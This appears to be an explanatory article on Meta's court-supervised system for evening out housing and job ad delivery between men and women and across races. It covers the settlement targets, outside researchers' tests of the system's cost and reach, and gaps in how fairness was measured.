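In January 2023, the Justice Department and Meta agreed on what share of housing ads had to meet each limit. These were the targets for sex.

| Largest gap allowed between the eligible ratio and the ad's audience | Ads with at least 300 impressions | Ads with at least 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| 5 percentage points | 78.3% | 84.5% |

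The targets for race were lower. The ten-point limit is also fairly loose. Men received 56% of the impressions of Lambrecht and Tucker's science careers ad. If half the eligible audience had been women, the gap would have been six points, which is within the ten-point limit but over the five-point one.

Timmaraju and colleagues, who work at Meta, tested the system on live ads for two weeks. When the system could only raise bids, the number of housing ads that missed the ten-point limit for sex fell by 54%. When it could also lower them, the number fell by 76%. They did not measure whether more people saw the ads or what advertisers paid.

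In July 2023, Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* reported that an outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, had confirmed the company was meeting the agreed standards. Guidehouse checked how Meta sampled the eligible audience and calculated the gaps. But Meta paid for the review and supplied the data, and Guidehouse didn't run ads of its own.

### What outsiders found when they ran the same ad twice

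In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Imana, Shen and colleagues tested the system by running ads with and without it. Advertisers have to declare housing ads, so the researchers couldn't run real ones unlabeled. They used six ads for other things, including a hair product, golf and two universities, and labeled one copy of each as a housing ad to switch the correction on. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget, and the target audiences contained equal numbers of men and women and of Black and white people.

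The system worked as promised for race, cutting the gap from above ten points to below ten in all 18 comparisons. The evidence that it works for sex is weaker, because the gap was already under five points without it in 15 of 18 comparisons.

However, the corrected ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose 12.0%. Meta had said its multipliers would not necessarily change what an advertiser pays. These figures don't isolate the cost of equalizing delivery between men and women, because the system was also correcting for race, which accounted for most of the imbalance. The two copies of each ad also went to different random audiences, so they may have faced somewhat different competition.

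The system evened out delivery partly by showing ads to fewer people. Without it, the hair product ad reached more women than men. In all three comparisons by sex, fewer women and fewer men saw the ad when the system was on. Evening out the audience for a job ad this way would make both men and women less likely to hear about the job.

Imana and colleagues also tried splitting the $20 into four $5 campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In most comparisons, each group saw more of the ad than under Meta's correction, and the cost per person was lower. This suggests that much of the extra cost came from Meta's design and was avoidable. Corpus and Koenecke found that splitting a budget on Google cost more than doing nothing, which is compatible with this result because Imana and colleagues compared splitting with Meta's correction.

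Meta voluntarily extended the system to American job and credit ads, without agreeing to any targets, and it seems to correct them less than housing ads. When the researchers labeled the hair product ad as a housing ad, about 43% of its impressions went to Black users. When they labeled it as a job or credit ad, 55% to 60% did, not far below the 60% to 65% with no correction. The researchers tested only one ad and measured race, so the system may do better at correcting gaps between men and women. But we can't assume that job ads get the same correction as housing ads just because Meta uses the same name for both.

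### Gaps in the settlement

The settlement measures balance by impressions rather than by the number of people who see an ad. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. The impressions are balanced, but 99 more men than women have seen the offer. Counting people would fix this, and Meta already reports this count, called reach, to advertisers.

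Each ad also counts equally toward the targets, whether it has a thousand impressions or a million, so Meta could meet them while leaving its largest campaigns uncorrected. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect using 32,867 political ads, for which Meta publishes size figures. Under the ten-point target for race, 19% of ads are allowed to miss the limit. If those were the largest 19%, they would account for 79% of all impressions. The researchers have no evidence that Meta does this, but the reviewer could check by comparing the sizes of the ads that pass and fail.

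The court's oversight of Meta ended on June 27, 2026, and it is unclear whether the company has kept the system running since. Corpus and Koenecke, whose study appeared that month, still described it as part of how Meta delivers housing, job and credit ads. The government seems unlikely to seek new targets, given the federal retreat from disparate-impact cases. Meta could keep using the system for housing ads, but that would now be voluntary, as it is for job ads.

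### Using gender to close a gender gap

One objection is that a platform can't correct a gap between men and women without taking sex into account, which is what critics wanted it to stop doing. It can avoid giving its delivery model each person's sex, as Meta does, but it still has to count men and women to find out whether there is a gap. If it removed all data on sex from the system, the gap would remain and the platform couldn't see it.

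Counting how many men and women see an ad is easier to defend than treating individuals differently, but Meta's system does both. It raises or lowers bids according to whether a person's activity resembles that of the group seeing the ad too rarely. If that group is women, a woman whose browsing looks more like a typical man's may not benefit, and could even become less likely to see the ad. Using her stated sex would be more accurate, but it would make the unequal treatment explicit, which could be harder to defend in court even if the purpose was to undo a bias the platform had created.

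Privacy is a stronger objection for some characteristics, such as race, than for sex. Most Facebook users have told the company whether they are men or women, but Meta has to estimate race from surnames and zip codes. Meta also argues that strict data protection laws may not give it a clear legal basis for using personal data to measure fairness. That could explain some caution in Europe, but it is a weaker reason not to count men and women, since Facebook already reports those totals to advertisers.

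### Ads that people don't want

Evening out delivery may also show people ads for jobs that don't interest them. Meta's system compares an ad's audience with everyone the advertiser targeted, whether or not they want that kind of work. Meta acknowledges that this could displace ads for jobs that the people shown the ad would prefer.

Whether this happens depends on the cause of the gap. In the worked auction, the website misses women because retailers bid more for them, and the women it gains by bidding higher are as likely to click as the ones it already had. Now suppose retailers bid the same for both sexes, but women are less interested and click on only 0.09% of impressions. The website then starts with 30% of women and has to bid 33 cents a click to win half of them.

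| Why the website reaches fewer women | Extra impressions needed to win half of women | Extra clicks | Extra cost | Loss to the website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailers bid more for them | 100,000 | 180 | $40.50 | $4.50 |
| They are less interested | 200,000 | 180 | $48.00 | $12.00 |

Correcting a real difference in interest takes twice as many impressions to produce the same number of clicks. But even in the first row, women ignore the ad more than 99% of the time. Another irrelevant ad is a small nuisance, while seeing the ad could matter a lot to a woman who does want the job. The harm is more serious if the ad displaces another job ad. A platform could avoid some of that harm by showing fewer ads for ordinary products to make room for job ads.

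### Equal impressions and unequal applications

Equal impressions don't guarantee equal numbers of applicants. Before the correction, the careers website received 750 clicks from men and 720 from women. Afterward it received 750 from men and 900 from women, because women who saw the ad were more likely than men to click. Someone who wanted equal numbers of clicks could say the original campaign was close to fair and the correction made it less fair.

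If the aim of evening out delivery is to give men and women the same chance of hearing about a job, the ad should reach the same share of each, even if one sex then responds more. An employer that wants a balanced group of applicants may need to do other things, such as changing the wording of the ad or how it screens candidates.
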